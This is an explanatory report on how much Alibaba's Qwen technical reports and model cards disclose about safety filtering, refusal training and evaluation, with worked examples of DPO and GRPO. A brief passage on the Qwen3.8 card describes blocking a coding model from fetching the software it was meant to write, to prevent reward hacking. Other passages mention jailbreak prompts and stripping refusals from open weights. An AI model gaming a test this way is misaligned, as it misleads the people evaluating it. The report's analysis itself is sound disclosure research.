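# What Qwen's technical reports and model cards disclose about safety

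## What documents does Alibaba publish with Qwen, and what counts as a safety disclosure?

Qwen is a family of artificial-intelligence models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Most are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write text themselves. Alibaba began testing the first model in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen and opened it to the public that September, after regulatory clearance. The models now range from about half a billion to 2.4 trillion parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. Anyone can download most of them, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* describes Qwen as the world's most downloaded family of such models.

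People who download a Qwen model cannot see Alibaba's internal tests, so they have to rely on what the company publishes to learn what it did about harmful behaviour. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the policy analyst Colville counts technical papers among the few public sources on safety incidents at Chinese laboratories, and says that many of those laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. If he is right, Alibaba may have run safety tests that its documents don't mention.

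### Technical reports, model cards and system cards

A technical report is a paper a developer publishes on a model's design, data, training and scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It is structured like a journal article, though often no journal has reviewed it, and its readers are mostly other engineers. The format doesn't require developers to discuss harm, and when they do, they tend to treat it as a detail of training.

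A model card is a short document published with a model's downloadable files. Researchers proposed the format in 2019 as a place to state a model's uses, limits and test results. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers post open models, the card often also serves as an instruction manual.

A system card is a developer's account of a released model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major model. Alibaba does not appear to have published anything under that name for Qwen. This alone doesn't show that Alibaba discloses less about safety, since a technical report could include the same material and a system card could contain little of it.

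The labels also cause confusion. In August 2026, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, reported that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or a model card for Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the models, has a card on Hugging Face for the downloadable version, which is named Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Qwen3.8-Max is a paid cloud product that adds image input and other features to that version, so strictly speaking it has no card of its own.

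Two further pages cover Qwen as a whole. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen/Wan*, a training-data statement last updated on 4 January 2026, describes how the company cleans the data for its Qwen models and for Wan, its image and video generators. Alibaba's *Model Governance* addresses prohibited uses, high-risk situations and enforcement. Neither page ties its general claims to a particular release, so they are hard to use as evidence about any one model.

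### How developers build and test a model

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in 119 languages and dialects. At the end of this stage, a model has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. If its data included instructions for making a weapon, it may continue such a text as readily as any other. Filtering the data is therefore a developer's first opportunity to reduce harm.

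Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate good responses to example requests. Some of these examples can teach refusal, such as a request for malware paired with a reply that declines and explains why.

After that, many developers train on comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. Its scores then steer the assistant's further training. If nobody asked the annotators to mark down harmful answers, the reward model learns little about harm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model in its loss, the quantity that training reduces. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative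 to a frozen copy of the model.

The Qwen reports use "alignment" to mean fitting a model to human preferences in general, whereas much of the AI-safety literature uses it to mean keeping a system's goals in line with human intentions. The GitHub introduction to Qwen3, for example, advertises "superior human preference alignment" and illustrates it with creative writing and role-playing. A claim of better alignment in a Qwen document is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is safer.

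An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba cannot recall a downloaded copy, see what its user asks or add a filter to it later. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Abacus AI, a San Francisco company, built a version called "Liberated Qwen" that answers any request. A closed model, by contrast, runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests and cut off accounts.

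The simplest safety test result is the harmful-response rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives a response judged harmful. The rate means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used and who or what judged the responses. Plain requests for something illegal usually produce a lower rate than jailbreak prompts, which people write to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. Red teaming is less scripted. Testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model and change their approach as they learn what works.

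A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators might give the model hacking exercises, or compare what novices achieve with and without its help. Refusal tests don't measure this, because a model could refuse every dangerous request and still have the knowledge to help. If the model's weights are open, other people can remove the refusals, so a low harmful-response rate is weak evidence about the worst a downloaded model could be made to do.

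### What came with each release

Dates up to the mid-2025 update of Qwen3 come from Qwen's release log on GitHub, except those for the first Qwen, QwQ and the specialised versions, which the log omits. The date for Qwen3.8-Max comes from Alibaba's release notice (2026). Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026) dates an open preview of Qwen4-Max to 11 November and the final version to 16 November. The other dates come from press coverage and the documents themselves. The last column lists the fullest documents known.

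| Release | Date | Weights | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | September 2023 (first weights in August) | Open | Technical report, September 2023 |
| Qwen1.5 | 5 February 2024 | Open | Blog post, model cards |
| Qwen2 | 6 June 2024 | Open | Technical report, July 2024 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | Open | Technical report, December 2024 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | November 2024 (preview), March 2025 | Open | Blog posts, model cards |
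| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Open | Technical report, May 2025 |
| Qwen3-2507 (update) | July and August 2025 | Open | Model cards |
| Qwen3-Coder (programming) | July 2025 | Open | Blog post, model card |
| Qwen3-VL (vision) | September 2025 | Open | Technical report, November 2025 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025; reasoning version January 2026 | Closed | Blog posts, API documentation |
| Qwen3-ASR (speech recognition) | January 2026 | Open | Technical report, January 2026 |
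| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Open; Plus version closed | Blog post, model cards |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (text, sound and video) | April 2026 | Closed | Technical report, April 2026 |
| Qwen3.6 | April 2026 | Open; Plus version closed | Blog post, model cards |
| Qwen3.7 | May 2026 (Max), June 2026 (Plus) | Closed | Blog post, API documentation |
| Qwen3.8 | 3 August 2026 (Max); weights 12 August | Open; fuller cloud version closed | Release notice, blog post, model card, architecture paper |
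| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | Press release, blog post, API documentation |

Four of these reports are general, each covering the main language models of one generation (Qwen, Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3). The last three came out after the model weights, by about a month for Qwen2, three months for Qwen2.5 and a few weeks for Qwen3.

The last known general technical report is the Qwen3 report of May 2025. There seems to be none for Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.8, although one could still appear. Qwen3.7-Max had none at launch, according to labindex, an online model catalogue that is not a strong source. The team's citation requests reflect this change. On GitHub, Qwen asks researchers to cite the technical reports for Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max, Qwen (2026) asks them to cite a blog post, and the Qwen3.8 card includes the same kind of request.

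The Qwen team still publishes technical papers, but their subjects have become narrower. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers speech recognition, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a model that handles several media at once. The Qwen3-VL report deals with images, and other groups already cite it, as in the *Singpath-VL Technical Report* (2026). The closest thing to a paper on Qwen3.8 is *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), whose subtitle lists evaluation, efficiency and training stability. None of these is the first place to look for how the team filtered Qwen3.8's text data or trained the model to refuse requests.

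Whether a Qwen model is open or closed doesn't reliably indicate whether it has a full technical report. Qwen3-Max, which The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* describes as available only through Alibaba's chat service and programming interface, came with marketing rather than a full report. So did Qwen3.7-Max. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba didn't disclose that model's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. But Qwen3.5-Omni is also closed and has a technical report, while Qwen3.8, the largest model whose weights Alibaba has ever given away, apparently has no general one. The apparent lack of a report for Qwen3.8 is the bigger safety concern, because Alibaba has the least control over a model once people have downloaded it.

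Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* treats the Qwen3 report as the most relevant document on how Alibaba acquires its data, but still scores the company 0 on that point.

### Reading the documents for safety

Six questions can be put to every document, whatever its title:

1. What did Alibaba remove from the training data, and how?
2. How did it train the model to avoid harm?
3. What did it measure?
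4. Who did the measuring?
5. What was the result?
6. What result would have stopped the release?

A passage is a safety disclosure if it answers at least one of these questions. Some answers are much more useful than others. "We filter harmful content" is a disclosure, but outsiders can't check it, whereas another laboratory can try to reproduce a harmful-response rate if the prompts are published with it. The sixth question is what threshold the developer set before testing. It is the hardest to answer after the fact, because without a threshold almost any result is compatible with going ahead.

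The Qwen3.8 model card answers none of the six questions. It gives the number of layers, the recommended settings and scores on 31 benchmarks, including programming, legal work and health questions. None of the scores measures how often the model gives harmful responses, and the card has no section on limitations or intended use. The closest it comes to discussing misbehaviour is a note on one coding test, which says the team blocked commands that would have let the model fetch the software it was supposed to write. This was to prevent reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way the testers did not intend. Colville points to a June paper by the Qwen team on training coding agents that discusses the same problem more fully. Safety-relevant admissions can therefore also appear in research papers that are not part of any model release.

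Alibaba may have given Qwen3.8 safety training that the card doesn't describe. In its January statement, Alibaba Cloud describes screening pretraining data for high-risk content and building question-and-answer pairs on harmful behaviour for post-training. That answers the first two questions in outline for Qwen models in general. But the statement has no test results, and Alibaba last updated it seven months before Qwen3.8 came out, so it is unclear whether the team took these steps for that model or how well they worked.

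Alibaba disclosed more about safety for Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company filtered the training data by the intent of the task, keeping material on finding and fixing software flaws and removing material on attacks. The company also added safety data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the measurements to a review by its internal experts.

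The result is available only in words, and accounts of it differ. Singh reports that internal testing found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that the evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. A model could explain a hazardous procedure competently but add little to what its user could find in a library, in which case the second claim would be true and the first doubtful. Neither account includes the name of a test, a score, or the level at which Alibaba would have held the model back.

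## What do the reports say about harmful material in the training data?

Most of what Alibaba has published about harmful text in Qwen's training data is in four short passages, one in each general technical report. The Qwen team mentions offensive or unsafe content in the first and last reports and discusses only quality in the other two.

### From the first Qwen to Qwen2.5

In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) say they extracted text from web pages, identified its language and removed duplicates. They then scored the text with several models, including some for spotting "potentially offensive or inappropriate content", and combined the scores with rules to filter out low-quality text. They also reviewed samples by hand. The finished dataset contained up to 3 trillion tokens.

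The team doesn't define "offensive or inappropriate". The phrase suggests insults and pornography more than weapons. A filter of this kind could let through a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus, because the text wouldn't be offensive. The team also doesn't give the score at which it discarded a text, or how much it discarded. It was more specific about protecting its benchmark results. It removed any instruction examples mixed into pretraining that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test questions.

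Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) don't mention safety in the passage on pretraining data in *Qwen2 Technical Report*. They refined the filter with more rules and models, and used existing Qwen models to remove low-quality text and write new text. This gave them 7 trillion tokens. A looser quality threshold produced 12 trillion, but a model trained on the larger set did not perform significantly better. They used the 12-trillion-token set only for the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B, and the 7-trillion-token set for the larger models.

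The passage leaves unclear whether the looser threshold also let in more harmful text. In 2023, the check for offensive content was part of quality filtering. If the team kept it there and relaxed all the quality checks together, Qwen2-0.5B was probably trained on more offensive text than the larger Qwen2 models, but not if the team left that check unchanged. This matters fairly little, because a model with half a billion parameters is the least able in the family to use dangerous knowledge.

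The team changed the filter again for Qwen2.5, and the passage on pretraining data again doesn't mention safety. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says the team used Qwen2-Instruct, the assistant version of the previous generation, to score samples on several dimensions, which it doesn't name. An assistant with some training against harmful requests might give harmful text lower scores, but the team's stated purpose was to separate high-quality text from low-quality text.

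The team also used these models to sort text by subject. In building its dataset of 18 trillion tokens, it cut back e-commerce, social media and entertainment, and increased technology, science and academic research. The cut in social media probably reduced the amount of abuse in the data, but the added science probably brought in more biology and chemistry with military as well as peaceful uses, unless another filter caught it. The team doesn't discuss either effect.

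### Qwen3's safety labels

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions safety again, as one item in a list of data labels. The Qwen team built an annotation system and used it to label over 30 trillion tokens by "educational value, fields, domains, and safety". The full dataset has 36 trillion tokens, so up to about 6 trillion may have had no label, or more if the team later discarded some of the labelled data.

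The Qwen team says the labels helped it filter the data and decide how much of each kind to use. It set these proportions at the level of individual examples, rather than whole sources or subjects as earlier researchers had, by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents of equal length, 600 of them forum posts and 400 scientific papers. A classifier labels 60 posts and 20 papers unsafe. Of these, 10 posts and all 20 papers also score high on educational value.

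| Rule (all figures invented) | Documents left | Labelled unsafe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Use only half the forum posts, picked at random | 700 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Drop every document labelled unsafe | 920 | 0 | 0% |
| Drop unsafe documents only if their educational value is low | 950 | 30 | 3.2% |

Without labels on individual documents, a developer can only change how much of a whole source to include. Halving the forum posts removes 270 harmless posts and barely changes the share of unsafe documents. Labels let the developer remove only the 80 unsafe documents. The last rule also uses labels, but it keeps every unsafe scientific paper, and those papers are the most likely to contain technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

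The Qwen team's description fits either of the last two rules. In the data passage, the team doesn't state the criterion it used to compare the small models. If it preferred the mixture with the best scores in mathematics and science, the comparison itself would not select against unsafe text.

To judge the filter, an outsider would need several facts that the passage leaves out:

- The harm categories. "Safety" could refer to pornography, personal data, political speech, malware or weapons.
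- The classifier's error rate, preferably for each major language, since Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and dialects. If the classifier in the example caught only four in five unsafe documents, there were really 100 of them, and dropping the 80 it found would leave 20 behind.
- The cut-off, meaning the score at which the team removed a document or used it less.
- The amount of text removed.
- Whether the filter covered weapons-related science at all.

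Stanford CRFM came to a similar view in December 2025 in its Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores AI developers on what they disclose. Alibaba got 0 on three indicators about data processing: its methods, the purpose of each method and how it carries them out. The graders said the company describes processing without giving the specific methods, and doesn't describe how it processes pretraining text. Alibaba also got 0 for disclosing whether any third party has direct access to the data, so no outsider is known to be able to check the filter.

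A developer that filters its data can still score zero on this index if it doesn't disclose enough. The graders also relied mainly on the Qwen3 report. Their sample answer that would earn the point for methods lists six steps, including removing web-page code, removing duplicates and identifying languages. Bai and colleagues had published much of that list in 2023, so on this point Alibaba disclosed less about its 36-trillion-token dataset than it had about a dataset one-twelfth the size.

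### Text written by earlier Qwen models

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen team says it used Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions to generate trillions of tokens of training data, including textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. It got trillions more from PDF-like documents, using a vision model to extract the text and Qwen2.5 to clean it up. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba a point for naming the models that produced its synthetic data and another for explaining their purpose. But the team doesn't say whether it put safety labels on any of this text.

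Filtering web pages doesn't remove what an older model has already learned from them. The published account of Qwen2.5's pretraining data doesn't mention a safety filter. If asked to write a chapter on virology, Qwen2.5 might restate facts that the Qwen3 team had removed from the web data, and a quality filter would rate its tidy textbook prose highly.

Qwen2.5 may have rarely or never produced harmful text for Qwen3's training data. Most of the requests were probably for ordinary mathematics, code and school subjects, and Qwen2.5 had some training against harmful answers. The team also used a general reward model to filter the synthetic data that Qwen2.5 itself was trained on, though the Qwen2.5 Technical Report doesn't say in that passage whether the reward model marked down harm. Running Qwen3's safety classifier over the synthetic text would filter out much of any harmful material, and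 the team may well have done so.

### After Qwen3

There appears to be no general technical report for Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.8, so there is no comparable passage for either. Neither the Qwen3.8 model card nor Alibaba Cloud's general statement of January 2026 shows what the team removed from the training data for a particular release.

Singh reported a rule for Qwen4-Max that separates fixing software flaws from attacking them, which is more specific than the word "safety" in the Qwen3 report. The rule is hard to apply because a detailed account of a flaw can help people patch it or exploit it. The error rate would show how well Alibaba applied the rule. For biological and chemical risks, Alibaba reportedly added safety data, which doesn't remove the underlying knowledge.

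### What a measured filter looks like

Three months after the Qwen3 report, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a filtering study that includes most of the missing numbers. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on unfiltered data, and for others they first removed text on dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and a biological attack.

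The researchers started with a list of 6,178 technical terms, drawn from papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. If a document contained two or more of these terms, a small classifier estimated how likely it was to belong to the target subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

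O'Brien and colleagues also measured the filter's mistakes. On a test set that included ordinary web text, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target, and the rest were harmless. The researchers accepted these false positives in order to miss as few target documents as possible.

A disclosure should include the cut-off, because a developer could truthfully say "we filtered with a classifier" whether the filter removed a little or a lot. With a cut-off of 0.0105, the classifier version removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase. With a cut-off of 0.5, it removed about 2%.

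The researchers tested whether filtering worked by asking the model multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
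| Dual-use biology, options judged separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | not given |

Filtering reduced knowledge of the target subject to the level of guessing on the harder version of the test, and lowered general ability by about half a percentage point. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. This result matters most for Qwen because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to training compute.

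The study's models were still very different from Qwen3. They were small, learned from mostly English text and had no training as assistants. The researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on the standard biology test, and scores on that test are only a rough measure of the ability to help with a weapon. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, and no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The researchers acknowledge that even 10,000 steps is a modest barrier. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and they suspect that good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

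Filtering may also work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes more vulnerable to certain attacks. They tentatively suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as abusiveness doesn't depend on particular facts. If they are right, the 2023 Qwen filter for offensive content targeted the kind of harm that filtering helps with least, and it would matter a great deal whether "safety" in Qwen3's labels included hazardous science.

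Alibaba could publish percentages and error rates without publishing dangerous material that might help attackers. The researchers similarly released their code, their models and a sample of the word list, but withheld the collection of removed documents. Other developers also omitted such details in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues looked at leading developers that had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data and found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result.

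## How do the reports say the models were trained to avoid harm?

Pretraining filters limit what a model knows, but post-training has more influence on whether it refuses a request. The Qwen team describes post-training in all four general technical reports. These descriptions cover safety in increasing detail up to Qwen2.5, but the one for Qwen3 has almost nothing on it.

### The first Qwen

Bai and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. In the only sentence about safety in their account of this stage, they report annotating data on "safety concerns such as violence, bias, and pornography". They don't say how many of these examples they used or what counted as a good response. An annotator could answer a question about a stabbing with a refusal, a helpline number or a careful factual reply, and each would train the model to respond differently.

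In this stage, the model predicts the next token as it did in pretraining, but the loss counts only the assistant's side of the conversation. The model therefore uses a harmful request as context but is trained to produce only the reply. The team trained it for 4,000 steps of 128 sequences each, for a total of 512,000 sequences, including any repeats.

The team then trained a reward model, first on a very large set of comparisons and then on comparisons with better labels. It sorted user prompts with about 6,600 tags to get a varied set. Qwen models of several sizes wrote the responses, annotators scored them under a standard guideline, and the team turned the scores into pairs. Whether the reward model learned to penalise harm depends on that guideline, which the team doesn't reproduce.

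The team tested how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. The reward model did so 74.78% and 69.71% of the time on the team's own two datasets, both of which the team calls "Helpful". The other five datasets are two of Anthropic's helpfulness sets, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, a Stanford set drawn from online forums, and an OpenAI set on steps in mathematical solutions. Anthropic had also released comparisons on harmlessness, but the team lists no result for them. These scores don't show whether the reward model would score a refusal above a harmful answer. The team calls accuracy an important but not exclusive measure, so it may have checked this in another way.

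Reinforcement learning can undo what a model learned in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) if the reward model doesn't account for harm. The team used a reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model generated two responses to each query, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from a frozen reference copy. For a single response, the penalty is roughly 0.04 times the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce it than the reference copy is.

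Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a detailed harmful answer and 0.2 to a refusal. Making the harmful answer 148 times as likely incurs a penalty of about 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, which lowers its score to 0.8, still far above the refusal's. If the reward model scores harmful answers below refusals, the same process strengthens refusals.

Bai and colleagues report that annotators preferred the version with reinforcement learning to the SFT version. But the annotators ranked responses on helpfulness, informativeness, validity and similar factors, using 300 Chinese instructions on subjects such as general knowledge, creative writing, coding and mathematics. It is also unclear which version the team released, because it calls the one with reinforcement learning Qwen-Chat-RLHF but lists the released assistants simply as Qwen-Chat.

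### Qwen2's written principles

Yang and colleagues say they wanted post-training to make Qwen2 "helpful, honest, and harmless" with little human labelling. Their supervised fine-tuning dataset has more than 500,000 examples covering seven skills, one of which is safety. They don't say how many of the examples cover safety, so there could be a few hundred or tens of thousands.

They generated some of the safety data with a technique they call "Constitutional Feedback". The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 for guiding a model with written principles. The Qwen team wrote down principles to follow and principles to avoid, then told language models to produce responses that complied with them and responses that violated them. An invented example shows how this could produce training data:

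1. The team takes a request for help reading a partner's private messages, and a principle against helping people spy on each other.
2. It tells a model to answer in line with the principle. The model declines and suggests how to raise the worry with the partner.
3. It tells a model to break the principle. The model explains how to install monitoring software.
4. The first answer can serve as an SFT example. The two together form a preference pair, with the first marked as preferred.

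Nobody has to judge the two answers afterwards, because the instructions already determine which is better. But this works only if the model follows the instructions. A model with earlier safety training may refuse to write the bad answer, or write a feeble one, and a model trained on that pair then learns little about realistic harmful responses. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they checked for this.

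The reports also don't reproduce the principles or say where to find them, and it is unclear whether Alibaba has published them elsewhere. The reports describe the guidelines as covering "safety and values". "Values" could mean honesty and courtesy, or the political limits that Chinese regulators set for public chatbots. Even with the same training method, guidelines aimed mainly at political speech would produce a very different model from guidelines aimed at weapons and fraud.

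### How DPO learns from a safety pair

Qwen2 learned from its preference pairs through DPO. The method starts from the same goal as reinforcement learning with a penalty. For a request *x* and a response *y*, the developer wants a model π that earns a high reward *r* while staying close to a frozen reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

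KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how much that difference costs. The best possible solution multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

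$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

DPO then assumes that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. *Z(x)* is the same for both responses, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that needs only the two models' probabilities. With *y⁺* as the preferred response, *y⁻* as the rejected one and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), it is:

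$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model being trained. At the start it is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio of the refusal is +2 and that of the harmful answer is −1. The refusal is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the harmful answer a little over a third as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin inside the brackets is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.554. Yang and colleagues don't give their value of β, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

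The loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios, so quite different outcomes can produce the same number:

| State of the model (β = 0.1) | Refusal's log-ratio | Harmful answer's log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Refusal more likely, harmful answer less likely | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both more likely | +4 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

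In the last row, the harmful answer is 2.7 times as likely as before training, although the loss has fallen. In the third row, both responses have become less likely, so other responses must have become more likely, and some of those could be harmful. So even if a developer published its DPO loss on safety pairs, outsiders would still need to see how the model responds to harmful requests.

After this offline stage, Qwen2 went through an online stage with new pairs. The current model wrote several responses to a request, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on those two. For a harmful request, this trains the model to refuse only if it writes both refusals and compliant responses and the reward model ranks the refusal higher. If every response complies, the model learns to comply more skilfully, and if every response refuses, it learns which refusal reads better.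 Yang and colleagues give little detail on what the reward model was trained to favour. Annotators ranked responses by preference, and the best one had to meet "established criteria", which the team doesn't list.

The team also tried to limit what it calls the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities when developers train a model on human preferences. For Qwen2, it used a special optimizer to do this. For the first Qwen, it mixed some pretraining data into reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues found that giving this data too much weight held back alignment to the reward model. If refusals come from the reward model, too much weight on pretraining data could weaken them too.

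### Qwen2.5's six criteria

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the labelling criteria that people and automated systems used to compare responses: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. It defines harmlessness as "avoiding any content that could lead to illegal, immoral, or harmful behavior". Debiasing means treating topics without bias over matters such as gender, race, nationality and politics.

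These criteria can conflict, because a harmful answer may be accurate, short and very useful to the person who asked for it. The table below gives one invented point for each criterion that a response meets:

| Criterion | Competent answer to a harmful request | Polite refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 1 | 1 |
| Harmlessness | 0 | 1 |
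| Debiasing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

If the criteria have equal weight, the labeller has no reason to prefer the refusal. The team writes that the model "must prioritize user safety", which suggests that harmlessness should decide such a case, but gives no weights or order of priority.

The criteria affect training in the online stage, where a reward model trained on the comparisons scores eight responses to each query. The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose six of the eight responses refuse a harmful request and score 1, while two comply and score −1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each refusal gets +0.58 and each harmful answer gets −1.73. Training then makes the harmful answers less likely.

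If all eight responses to a query get the same score, the model learns nothing from that query. The Qwen team therefore prioritized queries whose scores varied more. This makes sense for efficiency, and it concentrates training on harmful requests that the model handles inconsistently. But a request that the model answers harmfully every time might produce similar low scores and get little priority in training.

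The earlier stages of Qwen2.5's post-training have less to do with safety. The team lists nine improvements to SFT, including longer answers, mathematics, coding and logical reasoning, and none concerns safety. The list covers only changes since Qwen2, so older safety examples may still be in the dataset of over 1 million examples. The offline DPO stage used about 150,000 pairs and concentrated on tasks such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. The preferred response in each pair had passed a quality check, such as running the code or matching a known answer. So nearly everything published about safety in Qwen2.5's preference training, unlike Qwen2's, concerns the reward model.

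The team reports that this reward model chose correctly on 92.71% of the safety comparisons in Reward Bench, a standard test for reward models. On the harmlessness part of RMB, another such test, it scored 73.94% when choosing between two responses and 56.35% when picking the best of several. The corresponding helpfulness scores were 78.83% and 65.72%, so it was somewhat worse at recognising harm than at recognising help.

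These errors don't necessarily mean that Qwen2.5 behaves unsafely. The Qwen team warns that better scores on such tests don't necessarily lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. The assistant may also face easier cases than those in the test, or may have learned to refuse during SFT.

The Qwen team used only short instructions in the reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Turbo, a closed model that accepts up to 1 million tokens, partly because few suitable reward models existed for very long inputs. The team reports that this still improved the model's fit with human preferences on long tasks, but doesn't say whether the improvement extends to refusing a harmful request buried in a very long document.

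### Qwen3's four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a new training process for the largest models. The team wanted one model that could either answer immediately or first write out a long chain of reasoning, a behavior they call thinking mode.

| Stage | Training material | How the team checked or scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold start for long reasoning | Problems in mathematics, code, logic and science | Correctness, plus filters for faults such as repetition and guesswork |
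| 2. Reasoning reinforcement learning | 3,995 problems, each with a way to verify the answer | Verification of the answer |
| 3. Thinking mode fusion | SFT examples with and without reasoning, including creative writing and role-play | Correct reasoning samples; automatically generated checklists for direct answers |
| 4. General reinforcement learning | More than 20 kinds of task | Rules, reference answers and a reward model |

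The first stage would tend to exclude harmful requests, even if nobody intended that, because the team removed queries whose answers it couldn't easily verify. A request for a threatening letter, for example, has no correct answer to check against. The team then filtered out responses for six faults, such as wrong answers, mixed languages or a summary that contradicts the reasoning, but none of the six concerns harm. The second stage also relies on problems with checkable answers.

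Examples of refusal would fit naturally in the third stage. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists coding, mathematics, instruction following, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-playing among the data without reasoning. Unlike the similar list for Qwen2's SFT data, this one doesn't mention safety. The report presents these subjects as examples of a diverse range, so the data may still have included safety.

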